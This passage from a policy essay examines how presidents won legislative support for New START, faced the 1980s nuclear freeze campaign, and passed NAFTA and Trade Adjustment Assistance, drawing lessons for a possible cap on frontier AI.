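The $85 billion often quoted as what Obama paid for the Senate's approval of New START was the whole ten-year budget for the nuclear weapons complex, including money the government would have spent anyway. In May 2010 the administration sent Congress a plan to spend $80 billion. In August Senator Kyl said he wanted more, perhaps as much as $10 billion more, but denied that he was setting a price, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Senator Sets Terms for Backing New START* (2010). In November the administration offered an extra $4.1 billion over the first five years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Obama put the ten-year total at "over $85 billion" in a letter of 20 December to Senator Lamar Alexander, printed in the Congressional Record (2010).

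The last stage of the bargaining therefore added about $5 billion, roughly half of what Kyl had wanted. A fairer measure of the whole concession is the increase over existing spending. The weapons complex received $6.4 billion in 2010, and Obama promised about $21 billion more than the $64 billion that ten years at that level would have cost, before adjusting for inflation. Some of this increase would have come without a treaty, because the administration agreed that the laboratories and factories needed repair.

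Reif (2013) explained in *New START and Nuclear Modernization Funding* that a separate $100 billion was for missiles, submarines and bombers. Much of this equipment was ageing and would have needed replacement under any president, though its cost is sometimes included in the price of the treaty, for a total of $185 billion.

Despite the money, Kyl announced in November that he opposed a vote that year, and he voted against the treaty in December. The administration kept its offer open and found another Republican, Bob Corker of Tennessee, who, like Kyl, was more conservative than the senator with the deciding vote. Corker proposed a condition on missile defence, and John Kerry, who was managing the treaty for the Democrats, accepted it on the floor. Several former Republican secretaries of state also publicly endorsed the treaty.

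Obama also held the vote after the November elections but before the new Congress met. *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019) argues that this timing gave a few moderate Republicans enough political cover to vote yes.

Obama could promise to request the money, but only Congress could provide it. For 2012 he asked for $7.6 billion for the weapons complex, and Congress approved about $7.2 billion as both parties tried to reduce the deficit. A senator who votes for a treaty in return for a promise of ten years of spending has to trust several future Congresses to approve the money. Workers who supported an AI agreement in return for a president's promise of ten years of wage insurance would have to do the same.

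### Security, party and money

One could object that this is weak evidence about distributional politics, because senators judged whether the treaties were safe or followed their party, and nobody's job or profits were seriously at stake. Kreps and colleagues agree in part, writing that few interest groups are active in arms control debates and that the active ones tend to be ideological, unlike the lobbies in trade policy.

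The objection is strongest for SALT II and the test ban. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended SALT II's chances of ratification, regardless of what Carter offered Nunn. Fifty of the 54 Republican senators opposed the test ban, even though it threatened no large industry and the laboratories that might have lost from it had already accepted compensation.

The evidence for local interests is mixed even for New START, where the money went to particular places. Tennessee's two Republican senators, Corker and Alexander, voted for the treaty, and their state has a large weapons factory at Oak Ridge. But both Republican senators from Texas, which has the plant that assembles American warheads, voted no. Kyl, who bargained hardest for the money, represented Arizona, which has none of the major laboratories or plants. Kreps and colleagues describe the money as a side payment, but Kyl seems to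 have wanted the weapons themselves, as a matter of security policy.

The chemical convention is the exception, because companies knew what they would gain or lose and lobbied accordingly. Republicans held 55 Senate seats for the vote on the chemical convention in April 1997 and 54 for the vote on the test ban in October 1999, and Helms and Kyl opposed both treaties. Yet 29 Republicans voted for the chemical convention and four for the test ban. Business support plausibly explains some of that gap, since it gave Republicans a respectable ally in favor of the treaty. But two Republican presidents had shaped the chemical convention, Clinton had accepted 28 conditions, and the Senate voted on it before his impeachment. Two votes are not enough to tell how many of the 25 additional Republican votes were due to industry support.

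A cap on frontier AI would involve far more money than any of these treaties. Kreps and colleagues note that when an issue has large distributional stakes, more groups lobby, more of them need concessions, and the president has less of an information advantage over Congress. AI companies would probably know more than the president. Having one trusted senator vouch for the agreement so that the rest follow, as in their model, might then not be enough. Nuclear hawks accepted more spending on weapons outside the treaty in return for their support, but if a president won over AI hawks with new military data centres, the country would have more computers ready for training if the cap ever ended.

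Voters played little part in these bargains. In a December 2010 Pew Research Center survey cited by Kreps and colleagues, most respondents favoured New START, but 52 per cent had heard only a little about it and 31 per cent had heard nothing. Kyl and Corker could therefore bargain over nuclear budgets with little fear of public scrutiny. Senators had less freedom to do so in the early 1980s, when mass protests against nuclear weapons made arms control an election issue.

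## The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s

The nuclear freeze campaign called for both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In the early 1980s, millions of Americans signed petitions, marched or voted for a freeze, though President Reagan opposed it. The campaign is a rare case of American voters pressing a reluctant government to limit a technology race. The two governments never negotiated a freeze, and historians still disagree about what the campaign achieved.

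### A demand simple enough to vote on

Randall Forsberg, who wrote the freeze proposal, had worked earlier as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm. There she learned that American and Soviet negotiators had failed to ban all nuclear tests because one side wanted seven inspections a year and the other would accept only three, and she wondered why they had not settled on five. By 1979 she was studying arms control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and giving talks to peace groups, which wanted the United States to stop building nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that she told them most Americans would agree with them if they asked both countries to stop. She published the proposal as *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* in April 1980.

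Forsberg told Time, in *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, that the goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral". Few voters could judge whether SALT II's separate ceilings for launchers and for missiles with several warheads were fair, but anyone could understand a halt. A mutual halt answered the charge that the campaigners wanted America to disarm alone, and the promised verification meant that supporters did not have to trust the Soviet government. The version on California's ballot, reproduced by UC Law SF (1982), specified a halt that could be "checked and verified by both sides".

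Forsberg argued in *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze* that a complete freeze would be easier to check than a partial one, presumably because any new missile would be a violation and inspectors would not have to count up to a quota. Lowenthal and Freedman (1982), in *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress, agreed that satellites could monitor deployments and full missile tests, but thought production and component testing would be much harder to monitor. Inspectors enforcing a compute cap on AI would similarly be able to see large data centres but not research.

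A freeze also favours whoever is ahead. Lowenthal and Freedman thought the basic disagreement in Congress was about the nuclear balance. Supporters thought the two arsenals were roughly equal, while opponents thought the Soviet Union had an advantage that a freeze would make permanent. The United States leads in frontier AI, so a freeze there would instead require China to accept second place.

The campaign grew during a recession. Ronald Reagan's 1981 budget planned to raise defence spending from $162 billion to $343 billion by 1986 while cutting 83 social programmes (Peterson 2011, *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace*). Unemployment rose from 7.2 per cent in December 1980 to 10.8 per cent two years later. Many Americans connected the budget with unemployment, and the campaigners encouraged them to, using the slogan "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs" at their largest rally.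 But the money at stake was smaller than the slogan suggested. By Lowenthal and Freedman's figures, a freeze would have affected at least $14.5 billion of the 1983 budget, or between 8 and 14 per cent of the forecast deficit.

### The ballot measures of 1982

Local activists moved faster than the campaign's leaders wanted, putting the freeze on the ballot in western Massachusetts in November 1980, where it carried 59 of 62 towns. The organisers then set up their headquarters in St. Louis, away from the East Coast peace groups, and sought support from churches, unions and professional associations. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the freeze. On 12 June, nearly a million people rallied for it in New York, then the largest political demonstration in US history.

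Wisconsin became the first state to approve a freeze measure, in September 1982. Nine more states voted on freeze measures on 2 November. The percentages below come from Ballotpedia's *1982 ballot measures* and its pages on *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)* and *Rhode Island Freeze on Production and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons, Proposal 10*, except those for Massachusetts, North Dakota and Montana, which are estimates from ratios that The Michigan Daily (1982) printed two days after the vote.

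| State | In favour |
|---|---|
| Massachusetts | about 75% |
| New Jersey | 66% |
| Oregon | 62% |
| North Dakota | about 60% |
| Rhode Island | 59% |
| Michigan | 57% |
| Montana | about 56% |
| California | 52% |
| Arizona | 45% |

The campaign counted 10.8 million votes for the freeze that day and 7.2 million against, including votes in cities and counties that held their own ballots. The results did not oblige the federal government to act. California's measure required the governor to send a letter to federal officials, and Oregon's sent the president a message from the people of the state. By contrast, many of the local votes on data centres in 2026 were about whether anyone could build them.

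Most voters therefore risked nothing by voting yes. Coloradans also voted that day on a more concrete proposal, to let taxpayers put part of their tax returns into a fund for converting Rocky Flats, a nuclear weapons plant near Denver, to other work. They rejected it by 63 per cent to 37. Voters may have disliked the tax mechanism rather than the idea of conversion, but the result is a reason not to assume that people who favour a limit in general will still favour it when local jobs are at stake.

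### How the administration answered

Reagan came to office believing that the United States had fallen behind and should rebuild its arsenal before it negotiated. His aides saw the freeze as a threat to that plan. Robert McFarlane, later his national security adviser, told Wittner that the administration might lose congressional support for new weapons, and perhaps the 1984 election, because of the movement. He led a group of officials from the Pentagon, the State Department, the CIA and elsewhere who travelled the country speaking against the freeze. Reagan said that "foreign agents" had helped to start the campaign, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it.

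The White House also tried to split the movement. Many churches supported the freeze, and Peterson shows that Reagan's advisers used abortion and school prayer to draw conservative Christians away from the secular activists who ran the campaign. After Republican losses in the 1982 midterms, Reagan attacked the movement more directly. Peterson sees the culmination in two speeches of March 1983, one in which Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire and another in which he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles in flight. If Peterson is right, public pressure for limits helped produce a new weapons programme.

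Reagan also responded with proposals of his own. In November 1981 he offered the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its plan to put new medium-range missiles in Western Europe if the Soviets scrapped the ones they had aimed there. Large protests in Europe had opposed the American missiles. On the evening of the offer, a State Department official, Richard Burt, joked to a peace activist that the idea had come from the protesters' banners, according to History News Network.

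In May 1982 Reagan proposed cuts in long-range missiles, under the name START. *Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START)* (Wrenn, 1982) set out the terms for Congress. Each country would cut to 5,000 missile warheads, with no more than 2,500 on land. The total cuts were nearly equal, at about 2,400 warheads each. But the Soviet Union kept most of its warheads on land and would have had to remove 3,000 land-based warheads, while the United States would have removed none. The United States could also have built every new missile, submarine and bomber it was planning. Critics called the proposal a ruse to quiet the protesters while the United States rearmed. Officials replied that they were targeting the weapons most useful for a surprise attack. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that after the public backlash the administration reworked the idea of "strategic stability" to justify its own agenda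 at home and abroad.

Officials also complained that the freeze weakened their position in the talks. Lowenthal and Freedman reported that officials feared resolutions in Congress would show Moscow what Americans were willing to accept, while nobody could put similar pressure on the Soviet government. This is the Schelling conjecture in reverse, because a legislature impatient for any deal weakens its own negotiator. An American president negotiating with China over AI under strong public pressure for limits could have the same problem.

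### What Congress thought it safe to support

In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a resolution for an immediate freeze. Henry Jackson, who had compared SALT II to appeasement, joined John Warner in responding with a resolution for a freeze "at equal and sharply reduced levels". Their version would not have restrained any new weapons until both sides had agreed on cuts. Time reported in *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control* that the White House had helped to draft it and that 61 senators had sponsored it.

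Jackson's resolution shows how the campaign affected its opponents, since hawks evidently thought it safer to vote for a freeze of their own than to simply vote no. Alexander Haig, Reagan's first secretary of state, recalled in Time's *Alexander Haig* that some advisers wanted the president to call for a freeze after reductions. Haig objected that the public would notice only the word "freeze".

On 5 August 1982 the House voted 204 to 202 to replace a resolution endorsing an immediate freeze with a text close to Jackson's, which it then passed by 273 to 125. Reagan had lobbied members by telephone and gave the calls some of the credit for the result in his *Diary Entry* (1982). The November elections brought in about 25 more Democrats. CBS found that 55 per cent of the new members favoured the freeze, compared with 49 per cent of sitting members, according to The Christian Science Monitor's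 *A strong vote for nuclear freeze* (1982).

On 4 May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149, after 42 hours of debate. The larger margin exaggerates the change in opinion, because opponents had weakened the text. Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* summarises a clause that let the United States keep modernising and deploying nuclear weapons until the two countries had ratified an agreement, so a member could vote for the resolution without threatening any weapons contract. Mackay's contemporary account, *The nuclear freeze resolution*, describes another amendment that would have ended the freeze if reductions did not follow within a reasonable period. In the Republican-controlled Senate, Kennedy tried to attach a freeze to another bill that October and lost by 58 to 40 (Voteview, *Key Vote 98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317*).

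The ballot measures mattered because they gave politicians information about their own voters. Polls already showed about 72 per cent support nationally, but a count by state or county showed members of Congress how many constituents cared enough to vote on the question, and that local activists were organised there. In April 1982 the Federation of American Scientists predicted that legislators who opposed the freeze could be punished as opponents of the anti-abortion movement had been. A lobby that funded pro-freeze candidates later claimed part of the credit for defeating eleven House members. The recession probably did more to defeat them, but politicians worried about re-election may respond to such a threat before they know how serious it is.

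The campaign's electoral threat had limits. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform and Reagan still won re-election, so many people who liked the idea must have voted for a president who opposed it. It is also hard to find a weapon that the campaign stopped. In *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983) credited the campaign with Congress's decision to hold up money for the MX missile in December 1982. But a Senate subcommittee had voted 9 to 0 that March to withhold the money until the Pentagon decided where to put the missiles, a reason that senators with no interest in a freeze could share.

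### Did public pressure work?

Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist who had been a freeze activist as a student, concluded in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018) that the campaign made the administration open talks earlier than it had intended and hurry to prepare its proposals. He also concluded that protest had little influence on the terms once serious negotiations began. His earlier statistical study, *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998), found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks during the Cold War.

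The timing supports Knopf. Reagan announced his START proposal two months after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, and the talks opened on 29 June 1982, less than three weeks after the New York rally. Wrenn, who was writing for Congress that year and had no stake in defending the movement, also judged that the protests had played a significant part in speeding up the talks. The case that the American campaign influenced the zero option is weaker. Reagan offered it in November 1981, when the campaign was still small, and timed the speech for a European audience.

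Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the peace movement, credits the campaign with much more. He cites Reagan's remark to his secretary of state in autumn 1983 that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. He also cites Mikhail Gorbachev, Soviet leader from March 1985, who said his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. Peterson objects that the movement had lost its force before Reagan's re-election and did not influence policy in his second term, when he and Gorbachev made their agreements. Reagan had also wanted to abolish nuclear weapons since 1945, so the protesters may have brought out a view he already held.

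The American military build-up at first ended the arms talks, as the Soviet Union walked out when American missiles arrived in Europe in late 1983, according to Donaghy's *The Second Cold War*. Those who credit the build-up say that it left the Soviet Union no choice but to negotiate. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* quotes George H. W. Bush as saying in 1992, "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd." Gorbachev and two of his senior officials denied that American strength had intimidated them, though they had their own reasons to say so.

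The strongest evidence that the build-up worked is the 1987 treaty eliminating medium-range missiles, which largely followed the zero option. If European protesters had stopped the American deployment, Reagan would have had no missiles there to trade away. But much the same offer had failed in 1981, and the missiles were in place for more than a year before Gorbachev took office without producing an agreement. The change of leader in Moscow explains the timing of the treaty better than either the weapons or the protests. The campaign's clearest effect was on the timing of the talks, which opened before Reagan had finished the build-up he wanted to complete first.

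## NAFTA, the Trans-Pacific Partnership and compensation for workers

Trade agreements threaten jobs more directly than a nuclear freeze would have, because they remove tariffs that keep some factories open. American presidents have therefore offered workers compensation in return for the power to sign these agreements. In 1993 Bill Clinton won approval for the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) with Canada and Mexico. Barack Obama signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a larger agreement with eleven other countries, in 2016, but Congress never voted on it and Donald Trump withdrew the United States in January 2017.

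### How Clinton found the votes for NAFTA

George H. W. Bush signed NAFTA in December 1992, a month before he left office, and Bill Clinton had to get it through Congress. Ross Perot had just won 19 per cent of the vote as an independent candidate for president, warning that jobs would move to Mexico with a "giant sucking sound". Trade unions and most House Democrats opposed the agreement. The White House answered with a letter from 283 economists, twelve of them Nobel laureates, who said that fears of an exodus of jobs were baseless.

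About a week before the House vote, Clinton was still 30 votes short, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *NAFTA Final Approval Assured in Wake of House Vote* (1993). The House approved NAFTA on 17 November by 234 to 200, with 132 Republicans and 102 Democrats in favour, so it would have failed if 17 supporters had switched sides. The Senate approved it three days later by 61 to 38. A simple majority was enough because Congress used fast track. As a treaty, NAFTA would have needed two-thirds of the senators voting, and 61 votes would have been five short.

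Clinton had first tried to win over opponents with side agreements on labour and the environment, which negotiators finished in August 1993. The labour agreement committed each country to enforce its own labour laws. A country could be fined only for failing to enforce its laws on child labour, minimum wages or workplace safety, and a complaint about the right to form a union could lead to nothing more than talks between ministers. The unions still opposed NAFTA. The environmental agreement set up a commission to hear complaints and won the support of several large conservation groups, including the National Wildlife Federation, but not the Sierra Club.

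The White House then bargained with individual members of the House. On 3 November, American and Mexican officials agreed on terms to protect American growers of sugar, citrus and vegetables. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the votes of as many as ten undecided members depended on these terms. Clinton also promised to act if cheap Canadian wheat or peanut butter hurt American farmers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The North American Free Trade Agreement*. Other members obtained protection for tomato growers and money for a North American Development Bank, which would help pay to clean up pollution.

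Mexico bore part of the cost of these deals because its sugar would face limits. A foreign government that wants an agreement can make such a concession to help the other leader win ratification, at no cost to the American budget. But the deals also caused Clinton political problems. John Lewis, a Democratic congressman from Georgia who opposed NAFTA, complained to the Los Angeles Times that the White House was "selling like crazy". Two days after the vote, a senior congressional aide told the newspaper that some members were withholding support for Clinton's health care plan to see what he would offer them.

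Workers who lost their jobs received much less attention. Congress extended an existing programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, to people whose plants moved to Mexico or Canada. It also set up a fund for loans and grants to counties that lost jobs because of NAFTA. The fund received less than $45 million in total and took more than three years to start paying out, according to *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026). The difference fits Putnam's rule for side payments, since the sugar and citrus growers' representatives were undecided, while most of the textile workers' representatives had already made up their minds.

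### The compensation bargain

In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor pointed out that a government that cut tariffs could tax the people who gained and compensate those who lost, leaving nobody worse off. The usual economic test of efficiency requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do, but politicians have a harder test to pass because the losers can vote.

In 1982 the political scientist John Ruggie described the political version of this bargain, which he called "embedded liberalism". In his account, Western governments opened their economies to trade after the Second World War but kept the power to protect their citizens from the effects by spending on welfare, supporting employment, and restricting imports in an emergency. If he is right, voters accept open markets in return for this protection, and a government that lets it lapse should expect them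 to turn against trade.

Trade Adjustment Assistance was the main American attempt at this bargain. David McDonald, president of the steelworkers' union, proposed something like it to a government commission in 1954, and the commission rejected it by 16 votes to 1. John F. Kennedy took up the idea, which helped him win the unions' endorsement in the 1960 election. The Trade Expansion Act of 1962 gave the president power to cut tariffs and promised workers who lost their jobs as a result up to 75 per cent of their old wage for a year, with free training.

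For more than six years after the act passed, officials approved none of the 26 applications they received. Congress had tightened the eligibility rules while negotiating the bill, and the commission in charge interpreted them even more strictly. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, in the same act that created fast track, and the government certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration was stricter. According to Leibenluft, officials approved 81 per cent of claims in 1980 but fewer than 15 per cent in each of the next two years.

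Union leaders supported lower tariffs in 1962 in return for Trade Adjustment Assistance, but how much help workers received depended on how later presidents ran the programme and how much later Congresses spent on it. By the time the unions discovered how little help there was, the tariffs had fallen and they could no longer bargain by withholding their support. By the 1970s union leaders were calling the programme "burial insurance". The sugar growers made a safer bargain in 1993, because their safeguards were part of the terms of trade with Mexico and did not need new money every year.

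### What workers lost

Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues (2022), in *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals*, measured how badly NAFTA hurt the American counties that depended on tariffs against Mexican goods. They gave each county a score based on its industries in 1990, before the agreement:

vulnerability = sum of (L × R × T) ÷ sum of (L × R)

Here L is the number of the county's workers in an industry, R is how strong Mexican exporters were in that industry compared with their strength overall, and T is the American tariff on it. An invented county with 1,000 clothing workers (R = 2, T = 20 per cent) and 1,000 aircraft workers (R = 0.5, T = 2 per cent) would score 16.4 per cent. This is close to the clothing tariff because Mexican exporters' greater strength in clothing gives that tariff more weight. A county with only the aircraft workers would score 2 per cent.

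By 2000, employment in the most vulnerable quarter of counties had fallen by about 5 to 8 per cent relative to the least vulnerable quarter. Employment in the two groups had followed similar paths until 1993, so an older decline is unlikely to explain the gap. Half of all tariffs on Mexican goods fell to zero in the first year, although the economists had argued in their letter that tariffs would fall too gradually to cost jobs. Few people moved away from the most vulnerable counties. Disability benefits, food assistance and Trade Adjustment Assistance rose there, but by little compared with the jobs lost.

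These figures compare counties and do not measure NAFTA's effect on the whole country, which was probably positive but small. Choi and colleagues cite an estimate by Lorenzo Caliendo and Fernando Parro that NAFTA raised American welfare by 0.08 per cent. A gain that small would be far less noticeable to consumers than a factory closing would be to a clothing worker in a Southern town.

Imports from China had a larger effect. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. It allocated each industry's growth in Chinese imports to places according to their share of the industry's workers, so a town that made furniture or shoes counted as more exposed than one that made aircraft. Because American demand might have driven some of the imports, it used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries to isolate the part due to Chinese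 producers. It concluded that Chinese competition explained a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment. From 2000 to 2007, that competition eliminated between 1.5 and 2 million jobs, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*.

The same study shows that the government replaced little of the lost income. The table gives the estimated effect of each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker on a local area's yearly income.

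| Type of income | Change |
|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | −$549 per working-age adult |
| All government transfers | +$58 per resident |
| of which medical benefits | +$18 |
| of which retirement benefits | +$10 |
| of which disability benefits | +$8 |
| of which unemployment benefits | +$3 |
| of which Trade Adjustment Assistance | +$0.23 |

Some of the smaller figures are imprecise, but disability insurance clearly provided these places with more than thirty times as much support as the programme Congress had created to compensate workers. Most people who go on disability benefits never return to work.

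A later study followed the same places to 2019. NBER's *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition* (2025) summarises its finding that total employment in the exposed areas more than recovered after 2010, but the workers who had been there at the start did not recover. Former manufacturing workers moving into other sectors offset only 14 per cent of the fall in manufacturing jobs. Young adults and immigrants took most of the new jobs, many of them in low-paid work such as retail and hospitality. Such a place can have healthy economic statistics while a large group of its older voters remains worse off.

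### The vote on worker aid in June 2015

Obama needed fast track to finish the Trans-Pacific Partnership. In May 2015 the Senate passed a bill that combined it with a renewal of Trade Adjustment Assistance, which was about to expire. Fortune's *Obama stunned on trade defeat* (2015) described worker aid as a precondition for Democratic support of trade deals. House leaders split the bill into two votes so that Republicans could vote for fast track and Democrats for the aid. The bill would go to the president only if both parts passed.

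Union leaders saw that they could stop fast track by defeating the aid to workers. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, urged Democrats to vote against the aid, according to The Stand's *Fast Track passes House but fails for now* (2015). Obama went to the Capitol on the morning of 12 June to plead with House Democrats. A few hours later their leader, Nancy Pelosi, announced that she would vote no to "slow down the fast track", according to MPR News' *House rejects Obama on trade authority* (2015).

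House Democrats voted against the aid to workers by 144 to 40, and Republicans by 158 to 86, according to *House vote deals setback to Obama trade bill* (Martin, 2015). The two parties had opposite reasons. Dan Newhouse, a Republican from Washington state, supported fast track but considered the aid a waste of money. Only 28 Democrats voted for fast track itself, according to Foley & Lardner's *President's Bid for Fast-Track Trade Authority Fails, Stalling Trans-Pacific Partnership Efforts* (2015).

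Republican leaders then separated the two measures. They passed fast track alone and promised a vote on the aid afterwards.

| Date in 2015 | Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Senate: fast track and worker aid together | 62 | 37 |
| 12 June | House: worker aid | 126 | 302 |
| 12 June | House: fast track | 219 | 211 |
| 18 June | House: fast track alone | 218 | 208 |
| 24 June | Senate: fast track alone | 60 | 38 |
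| 25 June | House: worker aid | 286 | 138 |

Once fast track had passed, rejecting the aid could no longer stop it and would only have hurt laid-off workers, so most House Democrats voted for the same kind of assistance they had defeated thirteen days earlier. They had objected to fast track, which the aid was meant to help pass, and not to the aid itself.

Aid for workers won over few House Democrats, but it may have mattered more in the Senate. Fast track needed 60 votes to end debate there and received exactly 60, 13 of them from Democrats. Several of those Democrats had insisted that Congress vote on the aid. If the aid secured even one of their votes, it was worth the political trouble it caused Obama.

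### The 2016 campaign and the withdrawal

Twelve governments signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership in February 2016, when most of the leading candidates for US president already opposed it. As secretary of state, Hillary Clinton had praised the negotiations, but she came out against the agreement in October 2015 under pressure from Bernie Sanders, who had always opposed it. Trump attacked NAFTA as "the worst trade deal maybe ever signed anywhere". *Help for the Heartland* (Autor, Beck and colleagues, 2024) quotes him promising at a stop in Florida to "fix our trade" and bring jobs back to an area that had been "devastated".

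The agreement was also losing support among its usual backers in Congress. Orrin Hatch, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee responsible for trade, objected that it gave some new medicines too few years of protection from competitors. Republican leaders declined to hold a vote in 2016. Trump withdrew the United States by signing a memorandum on 23 January 2017, three days after he took office. He needed no vote because Congress had never approved the agreement. The other eleven countries signed a revised version in 2018.

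Obama wanted the Trans-Pacific Partnership but could not get it ratified, which was involuntary defection, while Trump did not want it. The difference would have mattered little to the Japanese government, which had spent years persuading its farmers to accept more imports.

It is harder to say how much job losses contributed to these events. The Trans-Pacific Partnership did not include China, so anger about Chinese imports could not have been a response to the agreement itself. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) compared counties and congressional districts that had faced more or less Chinese competition. From 2000 to 2016, the change in the Republican share of the two-party presidential vote was about one percentage point higher in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. In related work, the same researchers calculated that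 if imports from China had grown half as much, Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin, Michigan and the presidency.

That calculation depends on a small and only marginally significant effect, in an election so close that many other things could have changed the result. It also assumes that the imports influenced the election only through the local vote. Other researchers disagree about the direction of the effect in earlier years. *Did Trade Liberalization with China Influence US Elections?* (Che, Lu and colleagues, 2015) found that exposed counties first moved towards the Democrats, a gain that disappeared after 2010. Choi and colleagues found a clearer shift after NAFTA. The most vulnerable counties had been the most Democratic before the agreement, but they began to turn away from the party in the mid-1990s and by the early 2000s voted Republican at least as often as other counties.

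The effect on members of Congress is more consistent. Autor and colleagues cite work by James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall, who found that import competition made representatives of both parties more likely to vote for protectionist bills, with the effect about twice as large in competitive districts. A president trying to pass a trade agreement would therefore lose votes in both parties, especially among members who face close elections.

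### Whether retraining helps the workers who get it

Trade Adjustment Assistance had a poor reputation among economists, partly because it is hard to find a fair comparison for the workers who use it. People who sign up for two years of training may have worse prospects than those who find a job at once. In 2012 the research firm Mathematica completed the evaluation Congress heard most about, which the Labor Department had commissioned. It compared participants with similar unemployed people who did not take part, and put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant.

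Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, instead used the Labor Department's assignment of each group of laid-off workers to one of its investigators. Some investigators approved far more petitions than others in the same industry, so whether a group received help depended partly on chance. Hyman followed about 300,000 workers in Census Bureau data.

Workers whose petitions succeeded gave up about $10,000 in income while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than workers whose petitions failed. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. In areas with high unemployment, they were about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry. Their advantage in annual earnings shrank over time, and by the tenth year both groups earned the same.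 Hyman estimated the annual return on the programme's costs at between 0 and 9.1 per cent and thought this was a lower bound.

The two evaluations conflict less than they seem to. The Mathematica study followed people for four years, and many of them finished their training during the Great Recession. Hyman's result is more credible because he studied a longer period and used a better comparison, but it applies to borderline petitions, where the choice of investigator affected the decision, and may not apply to every worker in the programme.

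Wage insurance may work better than retraining. From 2009, when workers over 50 took a new job at a lower wage, the programme paid them part of the difference, up to $10,000. In research that Leibenluft describes, Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Those who qualified were 8 to 17 per cent more likely to have a job during the first two years and earned about $18,000 more over four years. The wage insurance brought in more revenue than it cost.

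But most of the workers who needed help never entered the programme. Between 2004 and 2006, at the height of the surge in Chinese imports, it covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training.

### Whether compensation reduces opposition to trade

Kim and Pelc (2021), in *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*, tested the bargain more directly by asking whether places that receive assistance ask for protection less often. Governments sometimes choose between the two. In 1976 American shoe manufacturers asked for limits on imports, and five of the six members of the US International Trade Commission recommended some kind of protection, but President Gerald Ford gave the workers assistance instead.

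Kim and Pelc compared each county's petitions for antidumping duties, which are tariffs on goods that foreign companies sell at unfairly low prices, with its record of applications for assistance. After accounting for import competition, they found fewer petitions in counties with more successful applications. Rejected applications had no such effect. The pattern also held within the steel industry, which asks for duties more often than most industries.

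Another possible explanation is that closed plants have no one left to file antidumping petitions, which come from companies and unions. Successful applications for assistance may come from places where plants have already closed. The result for rejected applications partly answers this objection, since those also came from places with layoffs. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours free trade, objected that Kim and Pelc had counted only antidumping duties and not the several other kinds of protection. The shoe case supports that criticism, because a year after Ford's decision Jimmy Carter negotiated limits on shoe imports from Taiwan and South Korea.

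Voters seem to notice whether help arrives. Yotam Margalit found that in the 2004 election, job losses caused by foreign competition reduced the incumbent party's vote more than other job losses did, and that the effect was larger where officials had turned down more applications for help. Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that Trump received a modestly smaller share of the 2016 vote in counties with higher approval rates. Both studies compare counties that used the same underfunded programme. They suggest that more generous help would have reduced the backlash, but not that it would have prevented it.

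Legislators respond less to compensation. The same Cato article cites Stephanie Rickard's finding that 70 per cent of the legislators who voted against freer trade also supported more spending on assistance, while supporters of freer trade were evenly divided. The programme therefore could not win over its strongest supporters in Congress on trade votes, as Obama found in June 2015.

### The lapse of assistance in 2022

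Trade Adjustment Assistance expired on 1 July 2022, when Congress failed to renew it despite Joe Biden's request for an extension. The Labor Department then stopped approving new workers. Fast track had expired the year before, and many Republicans had accepted the assistance only in exchange for fast track. With no large trade agreement before Congress, supporters of the programme had nothing to offer those Republicans.

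Layoffs caused by imports continued. By December 2024, 995 petitions covering 150,058 workers were waiting for a decision, according to United Steelworkers' *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination*. The union says workers who could no longer get help included about 1,925 at Electrolux in Tennessee and 1,300 at Tenneco in Ohio. The second Trump administration has proposed closing the programme entirely. Leibenluft notes that officials and AI companies nonetheless cite it as a model for helping people who lose their jobs to AI.

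### Who would lose from a limit on AI

Tariff cuts cause job losses, and governments then promise to compensate the workers. A limit on frontier AI might prevent job losses instead, but it would hurt other groups, including AI companies, shareholders, chipmakers, electricians who build data centres, and towns that expected the tax revenue.

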